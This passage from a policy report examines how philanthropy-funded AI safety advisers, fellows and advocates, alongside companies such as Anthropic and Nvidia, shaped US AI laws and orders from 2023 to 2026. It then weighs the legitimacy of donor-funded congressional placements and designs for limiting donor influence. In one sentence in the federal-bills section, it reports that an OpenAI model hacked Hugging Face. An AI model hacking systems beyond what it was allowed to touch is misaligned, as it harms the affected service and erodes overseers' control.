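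The core restrictions on China have survived, though Trump has allowed sales of some chips that Biden's rules would have blocked. The restrictions still matter politically. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December 2026 members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed.

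### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

Outside influence is easier to see in California, where an advocacy group can formally sponsor a bill. A sponsor has usually suggested the bill or helped write it, and the legislature names sponsors in its published analyses. One sponsor of SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. It is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

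Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The Action Fund's role is documented, but Open Philanthropy's grant went to the Center and didn't necessarily pay for the lobbying. The bill would plausibly have been weaker without the sponsors, although Wiener had published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and may have acted without them.

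The clearest evidence that an outsider changed this bill involves the AI company Anthropic, which wrote to Wiener in July 2024 asking for amendments. In August he removed a planned state agency for advanced models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He publicly acknowledged that he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, though not all of them. This is documented influence in the full sense because the record includes a dated request, a matching change and an explanation from the person who made it. No similar record exists for any funded fellow or adviser.

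Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on September 29, 2024, after OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Industry pressure plausibly contributed, but several Democratic members of Congress from California had also opposed the bill, which may have influenced a governor with national ambitions.

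Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who headed the Carnegie Endowment and later went to Anthropic. After the group published its report, Wiener revised a second bill, SB 53, to follow many of the recommendations. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn about dangers. It doesn't require developers to hire auditors. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

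Safety advocates also had a public role in SB 53, as Encode AI and the Secure AI Project were among its sponsors. It is less clear how much of their work safety philanthropy paid for, so it is only plausible that funded people took part. Their influence on the final text is also hard to separate from that of the expert group, the governor and Anthropic. If the advocates wanted another SB 1047, they did not get most of what made that bill strict. But without the campaign for SB 1047, Newsom might never have commissioned the report that led to SB 53.

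### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act's main author in the State Assembly, Alex Bores, has a master's degree in computer science and used to work at Palantir, so he needed outside technical help less than most legislators do. This makes it risky to assume that a safety group wrote his bill, even though groups such as Encode campaigned for it. These groups plausibly played a part, but the claim that Bores would have written a different bill without them is unsupported.

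The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The original version would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines. The law, which takes effect in January 2027, still requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, far sooner than California usually does. Companies had lobbied for a weaker law, so the amendments are plausibly a partial success for them. The later super PAC campaign against Bores suggests that some of the industry's investors still resented the bill, but it isn't evidence of who shaped the text.

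### The vote against a moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz promoted a version that used federal broadband money to pressure states. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill.

Safety groups campaigned against the moratorium, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote an article opposing it. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions, children's groups and musicians also opposed it. Such a large coalition probably did not need donor-funded safety advocates to win.

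The fight was closer than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was clear he would lose. The turning point came when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated with him. She objected that it would prevent states from protecting children, creative artists and others before Congress had passed its own protections. Concern about present harms therefore largely decided the most important vote on AI law that year, and the claim that safety philanthropy made the difference is unsupported.

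The vote was a clear defeat for the companies that wanted one national rule. Stan describes the industry's super PAC campaign for the 2026 midterms as a result of that defeat.

### Executive action in 2026

The administration considered stronger measures than it adopted. Officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for companies building the most advanced models, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump also backed away from an earlier safety order partly inspired by the release of Claude Mythos.

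The order Trump signed on June 2 asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before release. It also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of infrastructure such as hospitals and power plants can find and fix software vulnerabilities. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives officials no power to approve or block a model.

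*Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the order was considerably softer than technology companies and their lobbyists had expected. No published draft or email shows a company asking for the change, and the White House could have softened the order for reasons other than lobbying. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by the end of June, the administration's plans to vet models had shaken the industry, and some in it wanted a return to Biden-style regulation. The Commerce Department has also blocked two of Anthropic's models, which no company except perhaps a rival would have lobbied for.

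On September 29 Trump signed another order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The same day the White House unveiled an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

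In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form a safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the promises remain voluntary.

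The accord's resemblance to SB 1047, whose backers also wanted outside audits, is weak evidence that those backers influenced it. Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, has called effective altruism's ideology dangerous and would be unlikely to take advice from its donors. Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders helped fund Leading the Future. Industry has the more obvious route to influence, because the companies negotiated the terms themselves and can break them without penalty.

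### Federal bills in 2026

Congress produced many AI bills but no major AI law. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats quickly attacked the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, which suggests that safety groups did not write it.

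In July Obernolte turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, were among its five original cosponsors. The bill called for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. It also aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with a national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

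Senators were negotiating their own draft, which would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. This draft too would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Ten House members from both parties, including Obernolte and Trahan, wrote to their leaders asking them to act. They cited recent incidents at AI companies and noted that OpenAI took about a week to notice that its model had hacked Hugging Face. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) adds that the House was about to leave for a recess lasting until after the midterms.

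Three bills were competing by early December, and according to Hashim and colleagues, all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities |
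| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing a model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Schiff's MONITOR Act revives the licensing that Alstott and Altman promoted in 2023. This similarity doesn't link RAND to the bill, because by 2026 licensing was a familiar idea with many supporters.

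None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act was meant to produce uniform national rules, so at least one bill moved away from what the industry's super PACs wanted. Obernolte isn't a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The simplest explanation for the change is that Democrats had just won the midterms, and House Democrats had rejected Trahan and Obernolte's earlier attempt to freeze state laws. Safety advocates, unions and consumer groups also wanted the change.

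None of the reporting on these bills names a Horizon fellow or a donor-funded adviser as a drafter. Some may well have helped, but no evidence yet supports that claim. There is better evidence that Anthropic wrote its leaked draft, but Congress hasn't passed that one either.

### Where industry got its way

Some rules that safety advocates supported appear to have failed because at least part of the industry opposed them. One example is the GAIN AI Act, Senator Jim Banks's bill on chip sales. While hosting a Horizon fellow, Banks's office wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's relationship with China. The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence act, but Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025. Nvidia plausibly helped defeat the bill, but the claim that the fellow had a role in it is unsupported.

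Nvidia had also attacked a rule that Biden's Commerce Department issued in January 2025, which would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded it in May. Industry was divided, since Anthropic had urged officials to keep export controls, but Nvidia, which sells the chips, got the outcome it wanted.

After the Senate rejected the moratorium, the companies that had wanted it got something similar in Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. David Sacks's role in shaping that order is as well documented as RAND's role in shaping Biden's. But Sacks was a government official with strong views against regulation, so his role doesn't prove that any company dictated the text. The order also can't cancel a state law by itself, whereas a moratorium passed by Congress would have done so.

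Together with the SB 1047 amendments and veto, the narrowing of the RAISE Act and the soft June order, this makes seven times since 2024 that companies or their allies got at least part of what they wanted. The SB 1047 amendments are the only case with documented evidence that a company caused the result, and Newsom's veto then made those amendments irrelevant. The counterexamples are the moratorium's defeat, SB 53's passage and the blocking of Anthropic's models.

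### The tally

| Rule or proposal | Funded people and channel | Did they take part? | Did they change the result? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties, 2023 executive order | RAND (advisers) | Documented | Plausible | Revoked January 2025 |
| Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing framework | RAND (advisers) and a Horizon fellow (placed staff) | Plausible for RAND, unsupported for the fellow | Unsupported | Never passed |
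| Senate AI roadmap, 2024 | Horizon fellows in senators' offices (placed staff) | Plausible | Unsupported | Published, with no binding rules |
| Chip export controls from 2022 | Buchanan, recruited from CSET (adviser) | Documented | Plausible | Core controls survive, with exceptions |
| GAIN AI Act | A Horizon fellow (placed staff) | Unsupported | Unsupported | Dropped December 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund (advocate) | Documented | Plausible | Vetoed September 2024 |
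| SB 53 | Safety groups (advocates) | Plausible | Plausible | Signed September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Safety groups (advocates) | Plausible | Unsupported | Signed in weaker form, December 2025 |
| Defeat of the state-law moratorium | Safety groups (advocates) | Plausible | Unsupported | States kept their powers |
| June 2026 order and September accord | None identified | Unsupported | Unsupported | In effect, but voluntary |
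| FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills | None identified | Unsupported | Unsupported | Pending |

Funded people had a documented part in three of these 11 cases, as advisers in two and as an advocate in one. Only the chip controls survive, in weaker form. There is no documented evidence in any of the 11 cases that the result would have been different without the funded people. If Buchanan is counted as placed staff, that channel has one documented case, but Horizon's fellows still have none.

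The public record links AI rules to philanthropy-funded advisers and advocates, rather than to the fellows who have drawn much of the criticism. Tim Stretton's concern that fellows might write new laws was reasonable, because drafting is part of their job, but nobody has yet connected a fellow to a specific provision of an AI law.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the fellows are innocent or ineffective. Advocates want credit, and California publishes the names of a bill's sponsors. Think-tank experts testify under their own names. But a fellow's draft goes to a senior aide and becomes the senator's bill, so this table could omit even the most influential fellow in Washington.

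The records that could settle the matter are mostly closed. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. A member's office files belong to the member, who can destroy them, and most committee records stay closed for 20 years in the Senate and 30 in the House. The public generally can't request a president's records until five years after the president leaves office, so the drafts of Biden's order can't be requested until 2030, and some records will stay closed for longer. Until then, public knowledge depends heavily on leaks and on what the people involved choose to tell reporters. Journalists have looked harder for donor-funded authors in some offices than in others, so the documented cases may not be typical.

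## What legitimacy requires of funders and placed staff

Tim Stretton thinks Horizon's arrangement is wrong in itself, whether or not a fellow has ever rewritten a bill. Several political theorists give reasons that support him, but they mostly write about private money in schools, health care and elections, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to a Senate office.

### Private money and public decisions

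Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large foundations are hard to reconcile with democracy. Voters can't remove a foundation's leaders, customers can't abandon it, it can last forever, and taxpayers subsidise it. In *Against Big Philanthropy*, he calls big philanthropy "a plutocratic voice in our democracy".

Reich still sees two possible uses for foundations. One is pluralism, because they can pay for things most voters don't want. The other is discovery. Neither voters nor customers can punish a foundation for failing, so it can try risky or long-term ideas and leave the government to adopt the ones that work. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich puts more weight on discovery, since ordinary people's donations could also supply pluralism.

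Reich's discovery argument is probably the best defence of safety philanthropy. Politicians facing re-election tend to neglect distant dangers such as an AI catastrophe, and a donor could pay for research on one years before any government would. But the argument is a weaker defence of placing staff in government, because it assumes that officials will judge the donor's ideas for themselves, and a placed fellow may be the person who helps them judge.

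Emma Saunders-Hastings, who wrote *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), is harder on donors, though she accepts that many mean well and do good. In a podcast interview, Examining Ethics' *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she describes how the Gates Foundation offered money to states applying for federal education grants if they could show they shared its priorities for school reform. This gave a rich couple's preferences weight that other citizens' preferences lacked, even though nobody was being selfish and the state officials presumably just wanted more money for schools.

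Her second worry is paternalism, which means trying to influence people for their own good because you think you can judge it better than they can. This worry applies less to placed staff, because helping a senator who has asked for help with machine learning isn't insulting. A donor would be paternalistic, though, if it chose fellows to lead an office towards conclusions that the donor thought the office too ignorant to reach.

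Theodore Lechterman's *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021) argues that citizens must keep control of some goods, such as basic education and policing, however well a donor might provide them. *The Tyranny of Generosity and How We Can Tame It* (Lechterman 2022) points out that donors often paid for military campaigns in classical Athens, a practice hardly any theorist would defend today. Lechterman doesn't discuss legislative staff, but writing laws seems at least as public a task as policing. He would accept private help in an emergency, provided it was "temporary and transitional" and helped the government take over.

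Lechterman also objects that unlimited giving turns unequal wealth into unequal political influence. AI policy offers an example. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Deborah Raji told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network was far better funded and organised than this loose alliance. Fellows also stay for a year or two, much longer than the few hours a briefing lasts.

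The law professor Lawrence Lessig is more concerned with whom an institution depends on. In *Institutional Corruptions*, Lessig (2013) imagines a country called Lesterland, where candidates must do well in an election open only to people named Lester before they can face the other voters. No Lester has to bribe anyone, because politicians soon learn what Lesters like. Lessig thinks campaign donors are America's Lesters. *The Federalist* described the House as "dependent upon the People alone", but its members also depend on the roughly 0.05% of Americans who fund their campaigns, which Lessig calls corruption. One test he suggests is whether any citizen could join the favoured group, which is true of voters but not of large donors, since few people have a fortune to give.

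Donors who fund fellowships look like Lesters by this test, because few people could pay for a Senate aide either, but senators depend on them much less than on campaign donors. A senator who loses her campaign donors may lose her seat. If she loses her AI fellow, she has to find advice elsewhere, which is a serious problem only if she can't.

Lessig builds on Dennis Thompson's work on institutional corruption, but Thompson replies that you usually can't tell whether a dependence is improper without knowing what the institution is for. This seems right for placed staff. Every office depends on somebody for technical knowledge, and what matters is whether that person helps the office serve the public or pulls it towards the donor's aims.

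None of these writers offers a code for fellowships, but their arguments suggest six requirements: the host office's informed consent and control, disclosure of the original donor, recusal, openness to applicants with differing views, equal rules for all funders, and a plan to end dependence.

### The host office's consent

If donors threaten democracy by taking decisions away from officials, the obvious remedy is to let officials decide. The office should choose the fellow and direct the work, and it should know who is paying and how the intermediary picked its candidates.

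A case from Botswana shows why consent matters but may not be enough. *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*, by Saunders-Hastings and Reich, describes an HIV programme that the Gates Foundation launched there in 2000. By 2005 AIDS deaths had fallen significantly, but child mortality and pregnancy-related deaths had risen. Critics suspected that the higher salaries the foundation supported had drawn doctors out of primary care. Elected officials had accepted the terms, and Saunders-Hastings and Reich think it would be outrageous for the US government to block such aid. But they also argue that people can freely choose the best option from an unfair set.

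A congressional office that can't afford an AI expert is in a slightly similar position to Botswana, since it can have a free fellow or nobody. The comparison is limited because Congress sets its own budget, even if a single senator can't raise it, while Botswana didn't set the terms of the world economy.

Consent also leaves out the people a law affects. In *Critical Dialogue*, an exchange of reviews with Lechterman, Saunders-Hastings argues that an elected official's approval isn't enough to dismiss the concerns of affected communities. A worker fired by an algorithm never agreed to let a donor supply the senator's AI adviser. But the worker has no veto over the senator's other staff either, so if this objection ruled out placements, it would also rule out a lot of ordinary hiring. It is a more convincing reason for the office to consult such people than to refuse the fellow.

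### Disclosure and the AIPAC comparison

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices.

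The charge of masking is weak for the first cohort, since Open Philanthropy put its own name on the call for applicants. The charge was more reasonable by 2023, when Remco Zwetsloot didn't answer Politico's question about what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The funder's spokesperson, Mike Levine, wouldn't say how much it had spent on fellows since its first grant.

AIPAC exists to lobby on one subject, while Open Philanthropy also gave heavily to causes like global health. But in both cases a donor with strong views pays, through an intermediary, for experts on the subject of those views. Many people would object to AIPAC's experts even if each of them openly named the donor, so secrecy can't be their only objection. Anyone who accepts Horizon's fellows but not AIPAC's should be able to name a difference other than preferring one cause. Reich makes a similar point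 about Diane Ravitch, a critic of foundations that promote school reform, when he wonders if she would have celebrated them for backing reforms she liked.

The original donor can be difficult to identify. Tax filings collected by Grantable record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures gave 39% of that. Nearly half came from the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million), which both manage money for other people, so a senator given only those two names would learn very little about whose money it was.

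The main objection to disclosure is that people may dismiss good advice because of who paid for it. A fellow who correctly warns that a safety test is worthless shouldn't lose the argument because Dustin Moskovitz helped to pay her salary. This is a real drawback, but without disclosure an office can't ask whether the advice is slanted. A more worrying possibility is that the office will treat a conflict of interest as resolved once someone has disclosed it.

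### Recusal

Stretton would keep fellows off issues in which their funder has a policy interest, rather than rely on an announcement alone. He would also bar them from drafting legislation or educating lawmakers on subjects where their funder could conceivably gain.

Congress already has a version of this rule. The Senate Ethics Manual, quoted in POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, bars fellows from issues related to the interests of the "individual company or industry" that pays for them. The House manual says a fellow's duties shouldn't benefit the sponsoring organisation directly or indirectly. Neither text clearly covers a philanthropist who wants a law passed but wouldn't profit from it, so Stretton would in effect extend the rule from funders' financial interests to their beliefs.

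The obvious objection is that his rule would bar experts from working on the subject they were hired for. An AI fellow, for example, could do only general staff work. Donors could also fund only experts on subjects the donors didn't care about, and few would do so.

This reply is strong against Stretton's broad version. A narrower rule might apply only when the donor has taken a position on a particular bill, or owns part of a company that the bill would especially affect, so the fellow could still work on most AI issues. But it is hard to decide whose positions count. If only the donor's own statements matter, a foundation can avoid the rule by staying quiet and letting its grantees campaign. If the grantees' positions count as well, a funder as large as Coefficient Giving will have some connection to almost every serious AI bill, and the fellow will again have little AI policy work left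 to do.

It therefore makes sense to treat a donor's financial stake differently from a donor's views. A fellow should step aside from a bill in which the donor has a financial stake. If the donor only has a view on the bill, the office could keep the fellow on it but get a second opinion from someone that donor doesn't pay. Stretton might answer that if stepping aside leaves the office short of help, someone else should be paying for the expert. That is a fair point when another source of money exists, but when none does, his rule leaves the office with no adviser in order to avoid a biased one.

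### Selection, equal rules and an end date

A programme that supplies public servants should choose them for their competence, regardless of whether they support the donor's cause. Otherwise the donor can hardly defend the programme by appealing to pluralism. Advocacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union normally hire people who share their beliefs, but those people work for the group itself, whereas placed staff may work for a senator who has to hear several sides.

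Open selection may not achieve much if most applicants still come from effective altruist circles. Reserving places for dissenters would require someone to decide which kinds of dissent count.

Rules should also apply equally to companies, foundations and scientific societies, even though a company wants to make money and a philanthropist is usually giving it away. Lessig doesn't think an influence has to involve money to be corrupting. His example in *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013) is a judiciary that ideology has pulled away from its purpose. Equal rules can allow for the difference in motives by asking every funder about both its investments and its policy aims.

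But equal rules don't give people equal influence. A civil rights group could follow every rule and still be unable to afford a single fellow. Lechterman would reduce this inequality by giving every citizen a voucher to donate and selling extra vouchers at a rising price. That would require rewriting tax policy, which a fellowship programme can't do.

Finally, Lechterman's view implies that placements should have a planned end. Replying to Saunders-Hastings, he accepts that private bodies may have to stand in for a government that isn't doing its job. He thinks they then take on some of its democratic duties, such as giving affected people a say, and should still regard their role as temporary. But if Congress never pays for its own experts, the public will suffer for Congress's failure when the placements end.

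Calling support temporary can also be an excuse. Tadataka Yamada, who ran the Gates Foundation's global health programme, defended its selective projects by saying that it couldn't fill gaps in government budgets and that "we are not replacement mothers". Saunders-Hastings and Reich see in this a wish to have an impact without taking responsibility for the side effects. A donor that sets an end date should therefore also help the office replace what it will lose when the support ends.

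### Who owes what

Some of these requirements fall on funders and others on placed staff. Critics who treat a whole network as one actor can end up blaming a 25-year-old fellow for a billionaire's investments.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Funder | Publish its grants, investments and policy positions; stay out of selection; attach no policy conditions to the money |
| Intermediary | Choose on competence; tell applicants and host offices where the money began; refuse donors who want particular policies |
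| Host office | Direct the work; watch for conflicts; get a second opinion; plan to pay for the job itself |
| Placed staff | Tell supervisors about past employers, investments and job talks; include options the donor would dislike; step aside where they have a stake |

Open Philanthropy failed in its duties in 2021 by asking for applicants who shared its priorities. Applicants who answered honestly did nothing wrong. Senator Blumenthal's office later refused to say whether its fellow was working on licensing, and the office, not Horizon, was responsible for that choice.

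The funder's duty to attach no conditions comes from Saunders-Hastings, who would limit the tax deduction for charitable gifts to unrestricted ones. This limit would weaken a donor's control over an intermediary but wouldn't end it, because an organisation that needs another grant next year can guess what the donor wants. Reich credits the philosopher Seana Shiffrin with the related warning that a foundation's lack of accountability can spread to the groups it funds.

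The Senate makes each senator responsible for checking that a fellow has no conflict of interest. This is sensible because voters can hold a senator to account, but an office without its own AI expert will find it hard to check for conflicts well.

### The same test for three placements

Suppose a senator can choose between a Horizon fellow, an engineer whose AI company will keep paying her during a year in the office (a company secondee), and an AI fellow from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money for the AAAS AI fellowship, although the association's name sounds neutral and Zwetsloot and Levine both cited it in Horizon's defence. The rest came from foundations, individuals and nonprofits, including Horizon. AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or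 which office they joined.

| Requirement | Horizon fellow | Company secondee | AAAS AI fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and control | Passes if the office knows how Horizon chose its candidates | Doubtful, since she expects to return to the company | Passes |
| Original donor | Partly passes: much of the money came through funds that manage other people's gifts | Passes: everyone knows her employer | Partly passes: the companies are known, but some money came through other intermediaries |
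| Recusal | Fails Stretton's version if the work is on AI | Fails if the work is on AI, and breaks Senate rules | Fails if the work is on AI, because AI companies pay part of the cost |
| Open selection | Failed in 2021, passes on paper now | Fails: only the company's employees can come | Passes, if AAAS's account is right |
| Planned end | Fails: the programme is growing | Depends on whether another secondee follows her | Fails: AAAS has sent scientists to Congress since 1973 |

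None of the three passes every test. The secondee does best on disclosure and worst on almost everything else. Her case is realistic. POGO's *Congress Needs More Transparency to Reduce Industry Influence*, which examined more than 2,000 Senate forms on fellows' pay, found that senators followed the rules inconsistently and that industry-funded fellows sometimes worked on policies affecting the industries that paid them.

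More surprisingly, the Senate's rule, read literally, is harder on the AAAS fellow than on the Horizon fellow, because part of the AAAS fellow's funding comes from the AI industry, while Horizon's largest known donor is a foundation. AAAS could reply that no single company pays for any particular fellow, so she has nobody to please. That is a reasonable defence, but then Horizon should get some credit for its other donors too. Zwetsloot and Levine are right that critics should judge the two programmes by the same standard, though a critic could do that by objecting to both.

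### Whether being right would be an excuse

If the donor is right that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, complaining about who paid a fellow's salary seems petty by comparison.

Saunders-Hastings and Reich deny that good results settle the matter. They imagine rich parents who set up a trust for their adult children but release the money in stages and restrict how it is used. The children agree freely and end up better off, but the parents have insulted them by distrusting their judgment. The example is convincing about a family, but most people would accept an insult to avoid extinction. Lessig allows more room for justification. He says the *Washington Post* "corrupted" Richard Nixon's presidency, meaning that its reporting made the administration less effective and less trusted, and that the result was fully justified.

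So being right about the risk could excuse a donor for failing some of these requirements, but most of them don't get in the way of preventing a catastrophe, so there is no excuse for ignoring those. Naming the donor and accepting applicants who disagree about the risk don't make an AI model any more dangerous. But recusal or an end date could remove the only person in an office who understands the danger, so a donor who was right would have a decent case for ignoring these two requirements during an emergency. Lechterman would also accept private help in an emergency.

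But officials have to decide whom to trust before they know who is right. Disclosure and open selection help officials find out, so a donor who skips these steps because it is certain it is right makes its own mistakes harder to catch. If being right were an excuse for skipping them, David Sacks and some of the ethics researchers would claim it too, since they are also certain.

Being wrong about the risk doesn't make a placement illegitimate either. If a programme meets all six requirements and AI turns out to be fairly harmless, some senators will have taken bad advice, as they also do from their permanent staff, but they will have chosen the advisers and known who paid them.

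## Funding designs meant to keep donors out of government placements

A donor's promise not to interfere with fellows is more reliable if the donor has no practical way to break it. Programmes have tried to limit donors' influence by putting an organisation between donor and fellow, pooling several donors' money, or letting someone other than the donor choose the fellows. Governments can also pay for the experts with their own money.

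### An intermediary with a firewall

In the simplest design, a donor makes a general grant to a nonprofit without naming a fellow or an office. The nonprofit selects, trains and pays the fellows, the host office directs their work, and a firewall bars the donor from all of it. This stops a donor from placing an ally with the committee that is writing a bill the donor cares about.

Horizon separated its work from its donors in stages. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon's founders ran the first round as consultants to the funder. Open Philanthropy also listed the fellows on its own website. Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the plan was always to set up a separate organisation, with Open Philanthropy as one of several funders. Horizon also says it takes no corporate or government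 money, according to a June 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs.

Horizon became legally independent before it became financially independent. In 2022, the year of the legal separation, its revenue was $11,937,990, according to Civic Intelligence, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax filings. That is exactly the sum of two grants listed by Grantable, $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. (Grantable dates the larger grant to 2023, presumably because Good Ventures and Horizon recorded it in different years.) So Horizon seems to have had no other donors in 2022.

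Horizon received another $17.4 million in 2023 and 2024, and Grantable lists no further direct grants from Good Ventures. But almost all the new money came through donor-advised funds, whose donors can stay anonymous; the Maurice Amado Foundation gave $25,000. Open Philanthropy has made grants through an advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, one of the charities that gave to Horizon. Some of the money could therefore have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, though no public record shows that it did.

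A firewall also can't do much about a donor's choice of intermediary. A funder will back people whose judgment it trusts, and they may then make the choices it would have made. Horizon's board members, for example, didn't need instructions from Open Philanthropy to know what it cared about. Horizon's 2022 filing lists three voting members, its two founders and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET. Horizon counted only one of the three as independent.

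The other weakness is that the donor can refuse to renew its grant. Horizon is in a stronger position than most nonprofits. At the end of 2024 it had $19.9 million in net assets, nearly four times what it had spent that year, so it could keep operating for a while if it displeased a donor and lost a grant.

### A pooled fund with a cap on each donor

A pooled fund collects money from several donors in one account and pays every fellow from it, so no fellow has a personal patron. A cap limits how much of the budget any one donor can supply, so if a donor leaves in anger, the programme shrinks but doesn't close.

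Among the technology fellowships, TechCongress comes closest to a design that keeps donors out of placements. According to its *About Us* page, no funder provides more than 25% of its budget, it refuses corporate money, and funders have no say in how fellows are selected, trained or placed. In an undated notice on a job board, TechCongress gives the cap as 20%, so the limit has evidently changed.

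The Ford Foundation's grants to TechCongress show how hard it is for an outsider to check such a cap. TechCongress had a budget of about $2.9 million in 2024 (Impala, *TechCongress Foundation*). Ford gave it $615,000 for the year to September 2024 (Ford Foundation, *General support to manage a Congressional Innovation Fellows program*). That is about 21% of the budget, which is under the 25% cap but over the 20% one. Ford then approved $4,325,000 for the four years from April 2025 (Ford Foundation, *General support and core support for organizational strengthening*). Spread evenly, that is $1.08 million a year, or 37% of the 2024 budget.

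TechCongress may still be keeping to its rule, but it would need to spend at least $4.3 million a year, about 50% more than in 2024. The grant may have been intended to help it grow, and Ford might also pay different amounts each year. TechCongress could settle the question by publishing each donor's share every year. The Packard Foundation's support raises no such problem. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* records $450,000 over three years, which averages about 5% of the 2024 budget per year.

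A cap works only if it applies to the original donor. Cause IQ lists $622,825 in funding for TechCongress from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the New Venture Fund is another recent funder. Both pass on other people's money, so one rich person could give 20% through each and supply 40% of the budget without either grant breaking the rule. Nothing suggests that anyone has done this. A ban on corporate money wouldn't prevent it either, because a technology executive can give as an individual.

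Caps on individual donors also don't limit the combined share of donors with a common interest. Five technology companies provided about 35% of the AAAS AI fellowship's money, and all five have a stake in how Congress regulates AI. If they contributed equally, each gave about 7%, well within TechCongress's limit.

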